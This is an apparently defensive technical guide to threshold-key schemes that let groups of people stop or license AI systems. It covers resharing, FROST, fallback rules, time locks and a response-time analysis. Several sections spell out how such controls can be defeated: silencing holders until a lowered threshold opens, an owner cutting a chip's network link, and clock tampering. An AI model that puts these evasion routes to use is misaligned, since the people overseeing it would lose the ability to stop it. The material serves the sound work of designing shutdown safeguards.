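Shutdown schemes have an advantage here over the archive that Wong and colleagues were designing. The archive's new holders had to get g⁵ from the old holders, who might lie. If the old holders disagreed, the new ones couldn't tell who was lying and had to start again with a different set of t old holders. With a 4-of-7 rule and three saboteurs, 34 of the 35 possible sets contain a saboteur, so the worst case is 34 restarts. A designer can avoid this by also keeping a public record of g to the power of each holder's current share, which lets the new holders see immediately which old holder has split the wrong number. Sharma and Srivastava include a proof with the same purpose,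 which ties each old holder's new polynomial to their certified share.

A new holder could also block the process. In Wong and colleagues' protocol, every new holder must announce that the checks passed, and one objection aborts the process. Wong and colleagues assume that all the new holders are honest. A committee that can't be sure of this needs a rule for replacing a new holder who objects without good reason.

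The old holders shouldn't erase their shares until the new holders have signed a harmless test message and somebody has checked the signature against the machine's public key. Both sets of shares are valid in the meantime, which gives an adversary more to steal, but an hour or a day of that risk is much better than erasing the old shares and then finding that the new ones don't work.

### When a refresh is enough

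If no holder has left but someone might steal shares gradually, the holders can keep their places and replace only their shares. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed this in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995). The holders add a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the secret. For example, adding 4x to the line 5 + 3x gives 5 + 7x, and the shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9 modulo 17. An adversary who copied holder 1's old share, 8, and later copies holder 2's new share, 2, can draw a line through them, but its value at zero is 14 instead of the secret, 5. In practice, several holders each contribute a polynomial so that nobody knows the total change.

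If each share has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, a 3-of-5 scheme has a 1 in 130 chance of misuse over ten years. Refreshing the shares every year lowers this to about 1 in 10,000, because the adversary then needs three shares from the same year. This assumes that the adversary doesn't keep access to a holder's device after copying a share, since continued access would expose the new share as well.

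A refresh can also turn a temporary absence into a permanent loss. A holder who is in hospital during a refresh comes back with a share that no longer works with the others. Desmedt and Jajodia describe leaving a holder out of a refresh as a way to remove someone whose share has been stolen, but it can just as easily remove someone the group wanted to keep. An auditor should therefore check the attendance list for every refresh and ask how absent holders got their new shares.

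Desmedt and Jajodia also explain when a refresh isn't enough. If an enemy permanently controls two holders and is close to controlling two more, giving the same group new shares under the same threshold won't help much, and the group should raise the threshold. A growing organization may also need to raise it. Their example is the United Nations, where a threshold of half the members plus one increases as countries join.

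Some versions of both methods are insecure. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents two kinds of attack on this refresh method when secrecy must hold against unlimited computing power. It also shows that neither refresh nor the resharing alternative in the paper is secure against an adversary who moves from one holder to another over time. A designer should look for a protocol with a security proof that covers that adversary, rather than build one from the formulas above.

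### Repairing one lost share

If a holder is unharmed but their card has burned, the others can give them the same share again. In the 2-of-3 example, holder 2's share is halfway between the other two: (8 + 14) / 2 = 11. As before, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9 and keeping the remainder after division by 17, so holder 1 contributes 9 × 8, which leaves 4, and holder 3 contributes 9 × 14, which leaves 7.

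Holders 1 and 3 can't just send their contributions, 4 and 7, because holder 2 could double the 4 to get holder 1's share. Instead, each splits their contribution at random, modulo 17, and gives one part to the other. Holder 1 splits 4 into 6 and 15, keeps the 6 and passes on the 15. Holder 3 splits 7 into 4 and 3, keeps the 4 and passes on the 3. Holder 1 then sends holder 2 the sum 6 + 3 = 9, and holder 3 sends 15 + 4 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. Holder 2 adds 9 and 2 to get 11 and learns nothing else. Laing and Stinson survey methods of this kind.

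Repair always needs at least t helpers. *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes* (2016) explains that if t − 1 holders could work out another holder's share, they would have t shares between them and could act without a quorum. It also distinguishes schemes in which any large enough group can repair a share from those in which only certain groups can. The second kind can be more efficient. In one family of such schemes, each share is a bundle of smaller pieces that are also held by others, who can repair the share by sending copies. Repair then depends on which holders survive as well as how many, which *A Network Reliability Approach to the Analysis of Combinatorial Repairable Threshold Schemes* (2018) treats as a problem in network reliability. For a handful of people who may disappear in any combination, a scheme that works with any t helpers is the safer choice.

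Repair is quick and leaves everybody else's share unchanged, but it is the wrong response to theft because it gives the holder the same share the thief has. If a holder can't say what happened to a card, the group should assume that somebody has it and refresh or reshare.

The same calculation can produce a share at an unused point, which is a simple way to add a holder. Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic-FROST*, point out that holders can also use it to lower the threshold by one if they create an extra share and reveal it to everyone. Publishing a share is hard to undo, so this suits a group that is sure it wants a permanently lower threshold.

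### Changing committees with FROST

A designer is more likely to use existing software than to write any of this. One of the best-known threshold signature schemes is FROST, in which a quorum signs in two rounds of messages. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies it in detail. Two of its variants produce signatures that ordinary checking software for Ed25519 or Ed448, two common signature formats, will accept, so a machine needs no special circuitry to act on commands signed by a group of FROST holders.

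RFC 9591 covers only signing. It leaves key generation out of scope, apart from an appendix on using a trusted dealer, and has no procedure for refresh, repair or resharing. A supplier's statement that a product follows RFC 9591 therefore doesn't establish whether the product can replace a dead holder.

Cimatti and colleagues fill this gap by combining FROST with CHURP, a protocol that Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed for blockchains, where committee members come and go. CHURP uses a polynomial in two variables, with a higher degree in one than in the other. The holders sign with shares based on the lower degree. For a handover, they switch to shares based on the higher degree, so that an adversary with people in both the old committee and the new one would need more shares to find the secret. Cimatti and colleagues say their combination is the first protocol for this type of signature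 that can change both the committee and the threshold without a trusted dealer or a new public key.

It has two limits that matter for a shutdown scheme. Messages must arrive within a known time, so a holder who answers late may count as faulty. Also, t − 1 must be less than half of n. A 4-of-7 rule meets this condition, but a 5-of-7 rule, which a designer might want for resuming, doesn't. Wong and colleagues derive the same limit from the requirement that if t − 1 holders are saboteurs, the other n − t + 1 must include a quorum. Under a 5-of-7 rule, four saboteurs would leave only three honest holders. Five honest holders could still reshare with the basic algorithm, but no protocol can guarantee that five will be available.

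The software is less mature than the theory. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares*, a course for developers, says some libraries and apps can already repair and refresh FROST shares, but developers should treat these features as experimental until they have had a full security review. In September 2025, a warning appeared about the Zcash Foundation's FROST library. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58359* (2025), the library let users request a lower threshold during a refresh but didn't lower it. Attempts to sign with the smaller number of shares failed, and the refresh may have made the shares less secure.

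The threshold stayed the same because a refresh only adds to the old polynomial. The 3-of-5 shares above lie on 5 + 7x + x². A 2-of-5 refresh could add 4x, giving 5 + 11x + x², which still takes three points to determine. Resharing can lower the threshold because the holders build new polynomials of the right degree. Version 2.2.0 of the library rejects attempts to lower the threshold with a refresh. The maintainers advised anyone who had already tried this to move to a new key, which is impossible if the public key is part of a chip's circuitry.

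A talk listed by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes a FROST submission to the agency's call for threshold schemes as still in preparation. *PIVOT*, a preprint from August 2026, is meant for services that must last many years and resist quantum computers. It computes a secret function instead of signing orders, so a shutdown scheme couldn't use it directly, but its handover sequence is worth copying: agree on the new set of shares, switch to it, then erase the old one.

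### Old shares keep working

Resharing doesn't cancel the old shares, which still lie on a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret. Blockchain Commons gives the example of Alice and Bob, who use their 2-of-3 shares to replace Eve with Carol. Eve keeps her old share, which is useless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs. But if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign. Safe's *FROST Brings Secure, Scalable Threshold Signatures to the EVM* makes the same point.

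Not everyone has to delete for the old shares to become useless. Desmedt and Jajodia show that n − t + 1 holders are enough, because that leaves only t − 1 shares. The consequences differ a great deal with the threshold:

| Rule | Holders needed to reshare | Holders who must erase |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

A low threshold makes a stop command easy to reshare, but it also makes old shares hard to retire. If the threshold is two, two people who leave on bad terms and keep copies of their shares could stop the machine years later.

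Dead holders make this worse, because they can't erase their old shares. Suppose that three of the seven holders in a 4-of-7 scheme have died and the other four reshare. All four must erase their old shares. If one of them keeps a copy, an adversary who obtains it and the three dead holders' cards, perhaps from desk drawers or their families, has a quorum. Collecting and destroying a dead holder's card is therefore part of replacing them. Resharing early also helps, while more holders than the minimum are still there to erase their shares.

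Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a share. Holders can keep shares in devices that don't allow copying, and destroy or wipe the devices in front of witnesses. This makes cheating harder, but it still depends on the device preventing copying and on nobody having copied the share before it was stored there.

A multisignature scheme handles removal better than resharing does. Removing a person's public key from the machine's list makes their private key useless, even if they keep it. Safe, which makes multisignature cryptocurrency accounts, lists the ability to add and remove owners as one of their advantages. If the machine can accept a signed update to its list, a multisignature is probably the better choice for a group that expects to lose members on bad terms. Resharing is for cases where the machine's key can't change or there are too many machines to update.

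### How often to replace holders

Suppose each holder in a 4-of-7 scheme has an independent 10% chance each year of being permanently lost. If nobody replaces lost holders, each original holder has a 0.9⁵ = 0.59 chance of lasting five years, and the chance that fewer than the required four remain is 0.31.

Now suppose that the group makes good all its losses at the end of every year. It fails only if four or more holders are lost within a single year, which has a probability of 0.0027. The chance that this happens at least once in five years is

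1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵ ≈ 0.014

More frequent replacement reduces the risk further.

| Losses made good every | Chance of losing the quorum within five years |
|---|---|
| never | 31% |
| 2½ years | 11% |
| year | 1.4% |
| 6 months | 0.21% |
| 3 months | 0.03% |
| month | 0.001% |

Halving the interval from a year to six months makes failure more than six times less likely. Failure requires four losses in one interval, which is about thirteen times less likely in six months than in a year, but there are twice as many intervals in which it could happen.

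The lower rows understate the risk of failure if a single event can remove every holder. Suppose a tenth of each holder's yearly risk comes from such an event. Yearly replacement then leaves about a 6% chance of failure in five years, and replacement every three months only lowers it to 4.9%, because the shared event accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. On these assumptions, a group that already replaces its losses every year should disperse its holders before meeting more often.

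The delay that matters is the time between losing a holder and completing the resharing that replaces him. A yearly resharing schedule does little if a holder dies in March and the others still believe in December that he is just slow to answer. Resharing helps a little with detecting such losses, because everyone due to receive a new share has to respond.

A fixed schedule also works better with a trigger for extra resharing. After two losses, the 4-of-7 group has five holders and a live margin of one, so two more losses would leave it without a quorum. The chance of that happening before the next resharing is 8.1% if the resharing is a year away, and 0.6% if the group reshares within three months. A sensible rule would be to reshare every year, and also within a few weeks whenever the live margin falls to one.

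Each resharing carries risks, such as a faulty device, an impostor among the new holders or an old share that somebody fails to erase. These risks are a reason not to reshare every month, even though monthly resharing looks best in the table. If stopping and resuming use different secrets, the group has to reshare both.

### Backup copies of shares

The simplest protection against losing a card is a second card kept somewhere else. It needs no protocol and no help from the other holders, and unlike the methods above, it still works after the quorum is lost. If four of seven holders lose their cards in a flood and one of them has a copy in another city, the group can act again as soon as that person fetches it.

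Suppose half of each holder's yearly risk comes from losing the card and half from losing the person. If every holder keeps one backup that is as likely to be lost as the card, and replaces whichever is lost within the year, the yearly chance of losing a holder falls from 10% to 5.2%. Without any resharing, the chance of losing the quorum within five years then falls from 31% to 5.8%. Yearly resharing still does better, because a backup doesn't replace a holder who has died. A dead holder's backup is usable only if someone else can find and unlock it, which in effect makes that person a holder too.

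Backup copies also increase the risk of theft. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of compromise, a holder with two copies has a 9.75% chance that an adversary gets at least one. Under the 4-of-7 rule, this raises the chance of misuse from 0.019% to 0.25%, about thirteen times as high. Encrypting the backups, as Petrie recommends, reduces this risk, but the holder could then lose the password. A holder can also divide the backup among three relatives or colleagues under a 2-of-3 rule, so that none of them can use it alone.

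Backups make resharing harder. Every forgotten backup is an old share that nobody erased, so the holders have to find all the copies each time they reshare. A refresh also makes existing backups useless because they no longer match the current shares, and a holder may not discover this until an emergency.

According to Spark's *frost signing*, a set-up protocol for FROST called ChillDKG lets a holder recover their share from public data and a secret number stored on their device, so they need to keep only one small secret safe. A designer who plans to reshare should check that this recovers the holder's latest share and not just their first.

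### What resharing can't restore

Resharing gives new holders shares of the same secret, so it can't undo the theft of that secret. In a 4-of-7 scheme, an adversary who has copied three shares gets nothing from them if the group reshares and erases the old shares before the adversary copies a fourth. Once the adversary has four, they have the key and will still have it after every later resharing. They can then stop the machine whenever they like in a stop-command design, or keep it running in a run-permission design after all the legitimate holders have refused.

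The usual response to a stolen key is to replace it, but if the public key is fixed in the chip, the designer can only limit the damage in advance. Petrie's separate keys for separate batches of chips would do this, provided that each key has its own set of shares, stored apart from the other sets so that one burglary could not take them all.

Resharing can't help once the quorum is gone. If only three holders of a 4-of-7 scheme can still take part, they can't reshare, refresh or repair anything. A better protocol couldn't fix this, because any method that let three holders create a working set of new shares would also let three holders use the capability. Unless somebody finds a backup or a missing holder returns, the survivors can act only if the designers gave them another way to do so before the losses.

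## Set rules for acting after the quorum is gone

A fallback rule lets fewer or different people act after a set period without a quorum. The designers must specify in advance how long that period lasts, how to measure it, who may then act, what they may do, and who may object.

The US House of Representatives has a rule for forming a quorum if a disaster leaves it without a majority of its members. *What's in a House quorum* (Marquette, 2020) reports that the House adopted the rule in 2005 by 220 votes to 195 and had never used it by June 2020. According to the House's *Legislative Activities*, the House must first call its members for more than 72 hours in total, not counting recesses, without reaching a quorum. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, then gives the Speaker a "catastrophic quorum failure report". The Speaker discusses it with the leaders of both parties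 and announces its contents. After another long call, the members who have answered count as the whole House, and a majority of them is a quorum. If a missing member turns up later, the House adjusts the number.

Deaths and resignations lower the House's quorum even without the 2005 rule. *House Practice* gives the example of membership falling from 435 to 432, which lowers the quorum from 218 to 217. But somebody has to establish that a member has died or resigned, whereas the 2005 rule is for members who don't answer. A shutdown scheme that copied the rule would need a minimum number of survivors, because under it, if only five members answered, three would be a quorum. The scheme would also need a secure legal basis. One member objected in 2005 that the rule was unconstitutional, and the Speaker doesn't decide such questions, so the first real use could end up in court.

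### Measuring the silence

A group can measure silence from the last time a quorum signed anything or from the last time each holder answered a roll call. In a run-permission design, regular renewals show that a quorum exists. Holders of a stop command may have nothing to sign for ten years, so they need to sign a harmless "still here" message on a schedule.

If the lack of a quorum is enough to lower the signing threshold, insiders can lower it by refusing to sign. Suppose a 7-of-10 rule falls to 3-of-10 after 30 days without a quorum. If four holders refuse to sign for those 30 days, the other six can't form a quorum and the threshold falls. Three of the four can then authorize whatever they want. The fallback reduces the number of holders who must collude from seven to four.

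A roll call closes this gap if only holders who have answered it recently may use the lower threshold. The plotters would then need four people to stay silent and three to answer, for a total of seven again. A roll call also distinguishes holders who are absent from holders who disagree. If ten holders split six to four over whether to stop the machine, they lack a quorum for the order, but the fallback shouldn't start because all ten have answered.

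### Choosing the wait

The wait before the rule takes effect has to be longer than an ordinary breakdown. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that a fault on 23 October 2010 cut communication between 50 US nuclear missiles and a control center in Wyoming for nearly 45 minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crews took about that long to isolate the fault, and they moved control of all 50 missiles to one center. The Air Force found no sign of tampering. This technical fault would have triggered a rule that treated half an hour of silence as the loss of a center.

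Like a licence, the wait has to be shorter than the time in which the machine could do serious harm, which is often impossible for a stop command. With a 30-day wait, the machine may run for a month while nobody can stop it. Designers who would trust any three holders to stop it after 30 days may have no good reason to make them wait. Setting a low threshold for stopping from the start, and a higher one for resuming, is usually better than adding a fallback for stopping.

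A run-permission design can use a slow fallback, because the machine has already stopped when its licence expired and a long wait only delays the restart. The design will probably need a fallback, since otherwise losing the quorum leaves the machine off permanently.

### A threshold that falls over time

Lowering the threshold makes it much more likely that enough key holders will survive to meet it. If a disaster gives each of ten holders an independent 30% chance of being lost, at least seven remain 65% of the time and at least three remain 99.8% of the time.

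How the threshold can fall depends on how the designers implemented it. With a multisignature, the machine counts valid signatures, so it can require seven at first and only three once the quorum has been silent for long enough. A secret split with Shamir's scheme to require seven shares will still require seven in ten years, because the polynomial doesn't depend on time.

A threshold signature scheme therefore needs a second key. The holders get 3-of-10 shares of this key at the beginning, and the machine ignores signatures made with it until 30 days have passed without a quorum. The machine has to enforce the wait. If the holders share a secret that works by itself, such as a decryption key, any three of them can combine their second set of shares on the first day.

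### Emergency keys behind a time lock

Designers can give the power to a separate emergency group instead of lowering the threshold for the existing holders. The Liquid Network, a payment network that the company Blockstream developed to run alongside Bitcoin, did this. Its users deposit bitcoin in a shared wallet and receive tokens in return. *Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) reports that in September 2026, moving the deposits still took signatures from 11 of 15 members, called functionaries.

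If five functionaries disappeared, the other ten couldn't move the money. *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (Back, 2020) explains that the wallet therefore also accepts signatures from two of three emergency keys after a period of network inactivity, which was designed to be 14 days. Blockstream held all three keys offline in different parts of the world.

*Paralysis Proofs*, by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, describes a built-in Bitcoin instruction for this kind of wait. It blocks a particular way of spending a coin until a set time has passed since the coin last moved. Whenever the functionaries move a deposit, even back to their own wallet, its wait starts again. If nobody moves the coins for long enough, they become available to the emergency keys, so nobody has to declare the functionaries lost.

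In June 2020, this happened while the functionaries were still working. Their servers and the secure devices holding their keys had inconsistent settings for the lock, so the functionaries sometimes refreshed it just after it expired instead of just before. As a result, the two-key rule applied to 870 bitcoin, worth about $8 million, though nobody used the emergency keys. Back puts the exposure at 40 minutes. James Prestwich, the developer who disclosed it, put it at about an hour, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*.

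Blockstream already knew about the fault. It had postponed the repair partly because little money was at risk, and someone had to physically handle each device to update it. By the time the deposits had grown from 100 bitcoin to over 2,000, Covid lockdowns had made that almost impossible. The company instead changed the servers' software to refresh each lock seven days early. This shortened the guaranteed wait, so if the network stopped, some coins would become available to the emergency keys after seven days instead of 14.

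The emergency rule also concentrated control, because an adversary needed 11 keys from a federation of 15 members before the lock expired but only two keys from one company afterwards. Back said that a planned upgrade would let the federation reassign or disable the emergency keys and lengthen the wait. Any normal quorum should be able to make these changes to its own fallback, since it may stop trusting the emergency group.

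In September 2026, hackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin from the wallet. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) says that no key was compromised, and Narula explains that a software bug let the hackers create tokens unbacked by deposits. Emergency keys do not protect against this, because the functionaries were all present and approved the withdrawal. The operators then paused the network for repairs, and by 10 September it was producing blocks again, but without transactions in them.

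A time lock begins to open when the refreshes stop for long enough, whether the signers are lost or have only paused the system for repairs. Under the 2020 settings, a pause that also stopped the refreshes would have begun to open the lock within one or two weeks. Holders who suspend a system should therefore keep sending whatever message restarts the clock.

### Requests that succeed if nobody answers

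Zhang and colleagues propose a way to remove one missing holder at a time. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have a 3-of-3 rule and Alice disappears.

1. Bob posts a challenge to Alice on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and nobody can easily alter.
2. Alice has a fixed period in which to post a signed reply.
3. If she replies, nothing changes.
4. If she doesn't, the record of an unanswered challenge is a "paralysis proof", and Bob and Carol can act without her.

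Carol can't obstruct this, because she can't sign a reply for Alice. A general right to object, by contrast, would let one hostile holder block every request forever. But if Alice has died, a thief with her key could reply for her, and the group would keep waiting for her. A reply that unlocks or preserves great power should probably also require a meeting or video call with people who know her.

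Removing missing holders doesn't necessarily make a quorum easier to reach. Suppose the rule is a majority of four holders, which is three, and one holder vanishes. Zhang and colleagues reject lowering the requirement to two, a majority of the remaining three. While three signatures are needed, each survivor has a veto, and lowering the requirement would take it away. They are right about joint owners of money, who may have agreed to share it only because of the veto. For a machine that may be dangerous, survivors should perhaps lose their veto over stopping it but keep their veto over restarting it.

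A broader version lets one holder request an action, such as a shutdown, which takes effect after a fixed period unless enough others object. Suppose any one of ten holders can stop the machine on 48 hours' notice, and two objections cancel the request. A thief with one stolen share has to keep at least eight of the other nine holders from objecting, which is difficult if those holders are notified through several channels. However, two compromised holders can cancel every genuine request. The designer can limit this by letting a request go ahead despite objections once a third or fourth holder supports it.

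### Named successors

The designers can also name a successor for each holder. The machine stores both public keys and accepts the successor's once the holder has missed, say, two monthly roll calls. It must count at most one vote from each pair, in case the holder returns.

Giving each key holder a successor is safer than a falling threshold because the number of required signatures stays the same. It can also make losing the quorum much less likely. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of being lost, a 4-of-7 scheme lacks a quorum 3.3% of the time. If every holder has a successor with the same, independent chance of being lost, the figure falls to 0.008%. A successor who works in the next room gives much less protection, because one event could remove both people.

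Successors give an adversary more keys to steal. If an adversary can silence holders at will, stealing either the holder's key or the successor's is useful, so successors increase the chance of misuse as much as backup copies do. Successors also need to take part in drills, because someone who received a card eight years ago and has never used it may not remember having it.

### Minuteman's launch votes

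The designers of the US Minuteman nuclear missiles had to plan for an attack that killed most of the people who could launch them. Five underground centers, each with a crew of two, control a squadron of 50 missiles. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. The two officers in a center must turn their keys and switches together to cast one vote. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both.

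If the ground crews are lost, an aircraft can take over for the whole group of launch centers. The National Park Service says the second vote could come from an airborne command center, and Wiese adds that the missiles can be set to accept launch commands from the aircraft by radio. The aircraft is unlikely to be lost with the centers because it isn't underground in the same part of the country.

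One Minuteman launch control center could try to inhibit a launch, but several centers could override it. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Study Group* (1961) explains that an inhibit command protected against a mistaken or disloyal launch order, but an enemy agent could also use it to obstruct a real one. A second launch order therefore started the countdown despite the inhibit command.

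But after one launch order and one inhibit, the missiles stayed "cocked". Until somebody had visited each silo to reset it, a single order from a different center would launch them. The committee wanted the missiles to reset themselves after a short delay. In a shutdown scheme, an objection should likewise cancel the old request completely, so that anyone making a new request has to start from the beginning.

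The early design also let a single surviving center launch the squadron alone after a six-hour delay, according to an appendix to the 1961 report drawn from a study by John Bower of the RAND Corporation. Bower considered the delay a shortcoming. He proposed that launch orders expire after a short time, so that one center could normally never launch alone. A sole surviving center would instead send a coded roll call to the other centers, and if none replied, the missiles would accept its orders immediately.

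Bower saw an advantage in the fact that a squadron cut into several pieces could still fight. But a center with severed cables looks the same as a destroyed one. If an attacker isolated all five centers without harming anyone, each would hear no reply and could gain the power to launch the missiles it could still reach. The six-hour delay would at least have given people time to find the break. The committee recommended a different system for the first squadrons.

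Later safeguards made independent action harder. According to an official history quoted by Blair (2015), a former launch officer, the Air Force removed the centers' "independent launch capability" in 1977. From then on, crews needed an unlock code that arrived with the launch order. An officer quoted by Wiese says one crew can't launch alone.

A low threshold is much easier to defend for a shutdown than for a missile launch, because a shutdown can usually be reversed. Restarting a dangerous AI system is closer to a launch and needs similar caution.

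A missile system and an AI shutdown system should also respond differently to a broken connection. In the system that the committee recommended, cutting the cable from a center to a silo would have armed the missile, although firing it would still have taken a launch order. The engineers chose this to keep an enemy from preventing a launch, since otherwise one explosion could have disabled ten missiles. When an AI system might be out of control, it matters most that nobody can prevent it from being stopped, so a cut cable should bring the machine closer to stopping.

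### The silencing attack

A fallback gives adversaries a reason to silence holders. Under the 7-of-10 rule that falls to 3-of-10 after 30 days, a thief who has secretly copied three holders' shares could act alone if enough holders were silenced for 30 days.

If the thief can't interfere with anyone, the ten holders keep signing their monthly message. Each message restarts the clock, so the thief still needs four more shares.

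A thief with three copied shares only has to cut off four holders for a month. The other six can't form a quorum or restart the clock, so on day 30 the three shares are enough. The thief may never have to touch the holders' keys, because detaining the four people or blocking their messages would work.

If each share has an independent 5% chance of compromise, an adversary has about a 1 in 12 million chance of getting at least seven of the ten shares and a 1 in 87 chance of getting at least three. An adversary who can silence four holders triggers the fallback, which requires only three shares, so the scheme is only as secure as the weakest rule an adversary can bring into force. Even if the adversary has only a 1% chance of silencing four holders, the risk of misuse is about 1 in 8,700, or 1,400 times as high as without the fallback. The risk could be higher still, because an organization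 that can detain four people for a month can probably also steal keys.

The attack is easier if the adversary controls three holders. Those three can stay silent, so the adversary has to block only one more to leave just six answering. If only people who answered the roll call can use the lower threshold, the three have to answer, and the adversary must again block four others.

An adversary can also exploit the holders' silence without causing it. If an earthquake removes four holders, a thief with three shares and no other powers only has to wait.

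### Making silence harder to exploit

One remedy is to lower the threshold by one each month instead of by four at once, and to restart the clock whenever enough holders sign to meet the current threshold.

| Days without a quorum | Threshold | Holders an adversary must silence to reach the next step | Chance that enough shares are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 7 | 4 | 1 in 12 million |
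| 30 to 60 | 6 | 5 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 60 to 90 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 90 to 120 | 4 | 7 | 1 in 970 |
| After 120 | 3 | – | 1 in 87 |

A thief with three copied shares now has to silence four holders in the first month, seven by the fourth, and keep this up for 120 days. Six genuine survivors still wait only 30 days. Three survivors wait 120, which is reasonable because the smallest groups are the hardest to distinguish from thieves.

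Once the threshold has fallen, the rules could also require an objection period, in which the survivors publish their request and wait two more weeks while any two other holders can block it. The adversary would then have to maintain the blockade for 44 days instead of 30, but the survivors would also have to wait 44 days before acting.

Public notice makes those two weeks more useful because families, employers and journalists can look for the missing holders and help them answer by another route. Every adversary can also learn from the notice that the group is weak and when three shares will be enough, so the survivors should move their keys to safer places before they publish anything.

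Limiting the fallback to stopping the machine reduces what an attacker can gain. A thief who silences four people for a month can then only cause a shutdown, which the holders can reverse once those four can communicate again. But three genuine survivors can't restart the machine either, or appoint anyone who could, so any hospitals that depend on it may be without it indefinitely.

The powers could therefore arrive at different times. For the ten-holder scheme, a schedule might look like this:

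| Days without a quorum | What any three holders who answered the roll call may do |
|---|---|
| 30 | Publish a request to stop the machine |
| 37 | Stop it, unless two other holders have objected |
| 90 | Publish a list of proposed new holders, after an outside body has confirmed the losses |
| 120 | Install the new holders, unless two of the original holders have objected |

The three survivors never restart the machine themselves. They appoint a new group of ten, and seven of those ten must agree to resume.

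Appointing new holders is simple with a multisignature, because the machine can accept a new list of public keys. If the machine can't accept new keys, the survivors can't replace the main key's holders, because resharing that key takes a quorum. They could reshare a second key that already has a threshold of three and raise its threshold to seven. But the old shares would still work unless eight of the ten were erased, and dead holders can't erase theirs.

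### A clock and a record that people can trust

All of these rules depend on how much time has passed, and an adversary may be able to tamper with the clock. If the clock runs fast, the fallback takes effect early and a thief needs fewer shares. If it stops, the survivors never get their powers.

A secure processor alone can't reliably control when a fallback opens. Zhang and colleagues point out that Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, relies on the surrounding computer for its connection to a timer. A hostile computer can delay the timer's messages, so the protected program can verify only that at least a certain amount of time has passed. This prevents anyone from opening a fallback early but lets the computer's owner keep it shut. Without extra protection, the owner may also be able to restore the program to an earlier state, so that it loses its record of a reply it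 has received. Their Bitcoin design uses the blockchain's own time lock, so the processor doesn't have to track the date.

Anyone who can change the timer can give the fallback group control whenever they like, for example by sending the machine an update that cuts the wait from 30 days to 30 minutes. The Bitcoin developer Michael Folkson made a similar argument after the 2026 theft from Liquid. Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* reports that he called the arrangement "effectively single sig", because whoever writes the code that determines which withdrawals are valid can move the funds. Changing the wait should therefore take at least as many signatures as the most powerful action the fallback allows. The holders should also check the setting on the machine itself, since Liquid's devices and servers had different timer settings.

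The record of silence can lose a genuine reply, which makes a living holder appear dead, or accept a forged one, which keeps the fallback from opening after the holder has died. A public blockchain helps because anyone can see a challenge, many computers will pass on the reply, and nobody can easily delete it afterwards. A holder who can't send a reply, such as one jailed without a phone, will still appear dead.

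AI chips pose a particular difficulty because their owners control which messages reach them. Suppose a chip lowers its threshold for renewing a licence after 30 days without a message from the holders. An owner with three stolen shares could unplug the network cable and wait for the threshold to drop, even though all ten holders are alive and sending messages. The chip therefore shouldn't treat missing messages as evidence that holders are lost. It could require a signed statement from, say, five of seven independent record keepers that no quorum has answered the roll call. Adversaries can corrupt record keepers and disasters can scatter them, so this group needs a threshold too.

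The designer also has to decide what the machine does when it can't establish the time or get such a statement. When survivors try to use a power to resume operation or appoint new holders, the machine should assume that no time has passed, so that an attacker gains nothing by breaking the clock. If it made the same assumption about the power to stop, anyone who broke the clock could keep the survivors from ever using their fallback. If nobody can otherwise stop the machine, it should treat a long clock failure as an expired licence and shut down.

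## Test that a quorum can still act in time

A fallback rule helps a group that has already lost its quorum. Regular tests can reveal losses earlier, while the group still has enough working holders to replace the missing ones. They also show how long a quorum takes to assemble, which matters because a late shutdown order can't prevent damage that has already happened.

### Losses slow a quorum before they prevent one

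Suppose a 4-of-7 group gets an emergency call, and each holder takes two hours on average to answer. Assume response times are independent and exponential, so a holder who hasn't answered yet has the same chance of answering in the next minute however long the wait has been. When k holders haven't answered, the average wait for the next answer is 2/k hours. The group therefore gets its fourth answer after an average of 2/7 + 2/6 + 2/5 + 2/4 hours, or about 1.5 hours.

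If three holders have died, the other four must all answer. That takes 2/4 + 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1 hours, or about 4.2 hours, and nearly half of it is spent waiting for the last person. In general, if m is the average response time, the expected time to the t-th answer is

m(H(n) − H(n − t))

where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

The live margin in the table is the number of holders recently shown able to act, minus the threshold.

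| Working holders | Live margin | Average time to four answers | Chance of four answers within 4 hours | Within 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 hours | 99% | 28% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.9 hours | 96% | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 hours | 86% | 8% |
| 4 | 0 | 4.2 hours | 56% | 2% |

With four holders left, the group still has a quorum but misses a four-hour deadline 44% of the time. If the machine could do serious harm within an hour, even the full group would usually be too slow, with only a 28% chance of acting in time. Lowering the threshold for stopping to two would raise that chance to 83%. Keeping the threshold at four and cutting the average response time to 20 minutes, perhaps with a duty roster, would raise it to 99.98%.

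Real response times are probably longer than those calculated with the formula, because key holders are sometimes asleep or on a plane. If four of the seven live in one time zone and silence their phones at night, the group may have no quorum for six hours even though no holder has been lost. The test should also measure the time until the machine has carried out the order, since a holder who answers the phone may still need an hour to fetch a card from the bank.

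### A routine for testing holders

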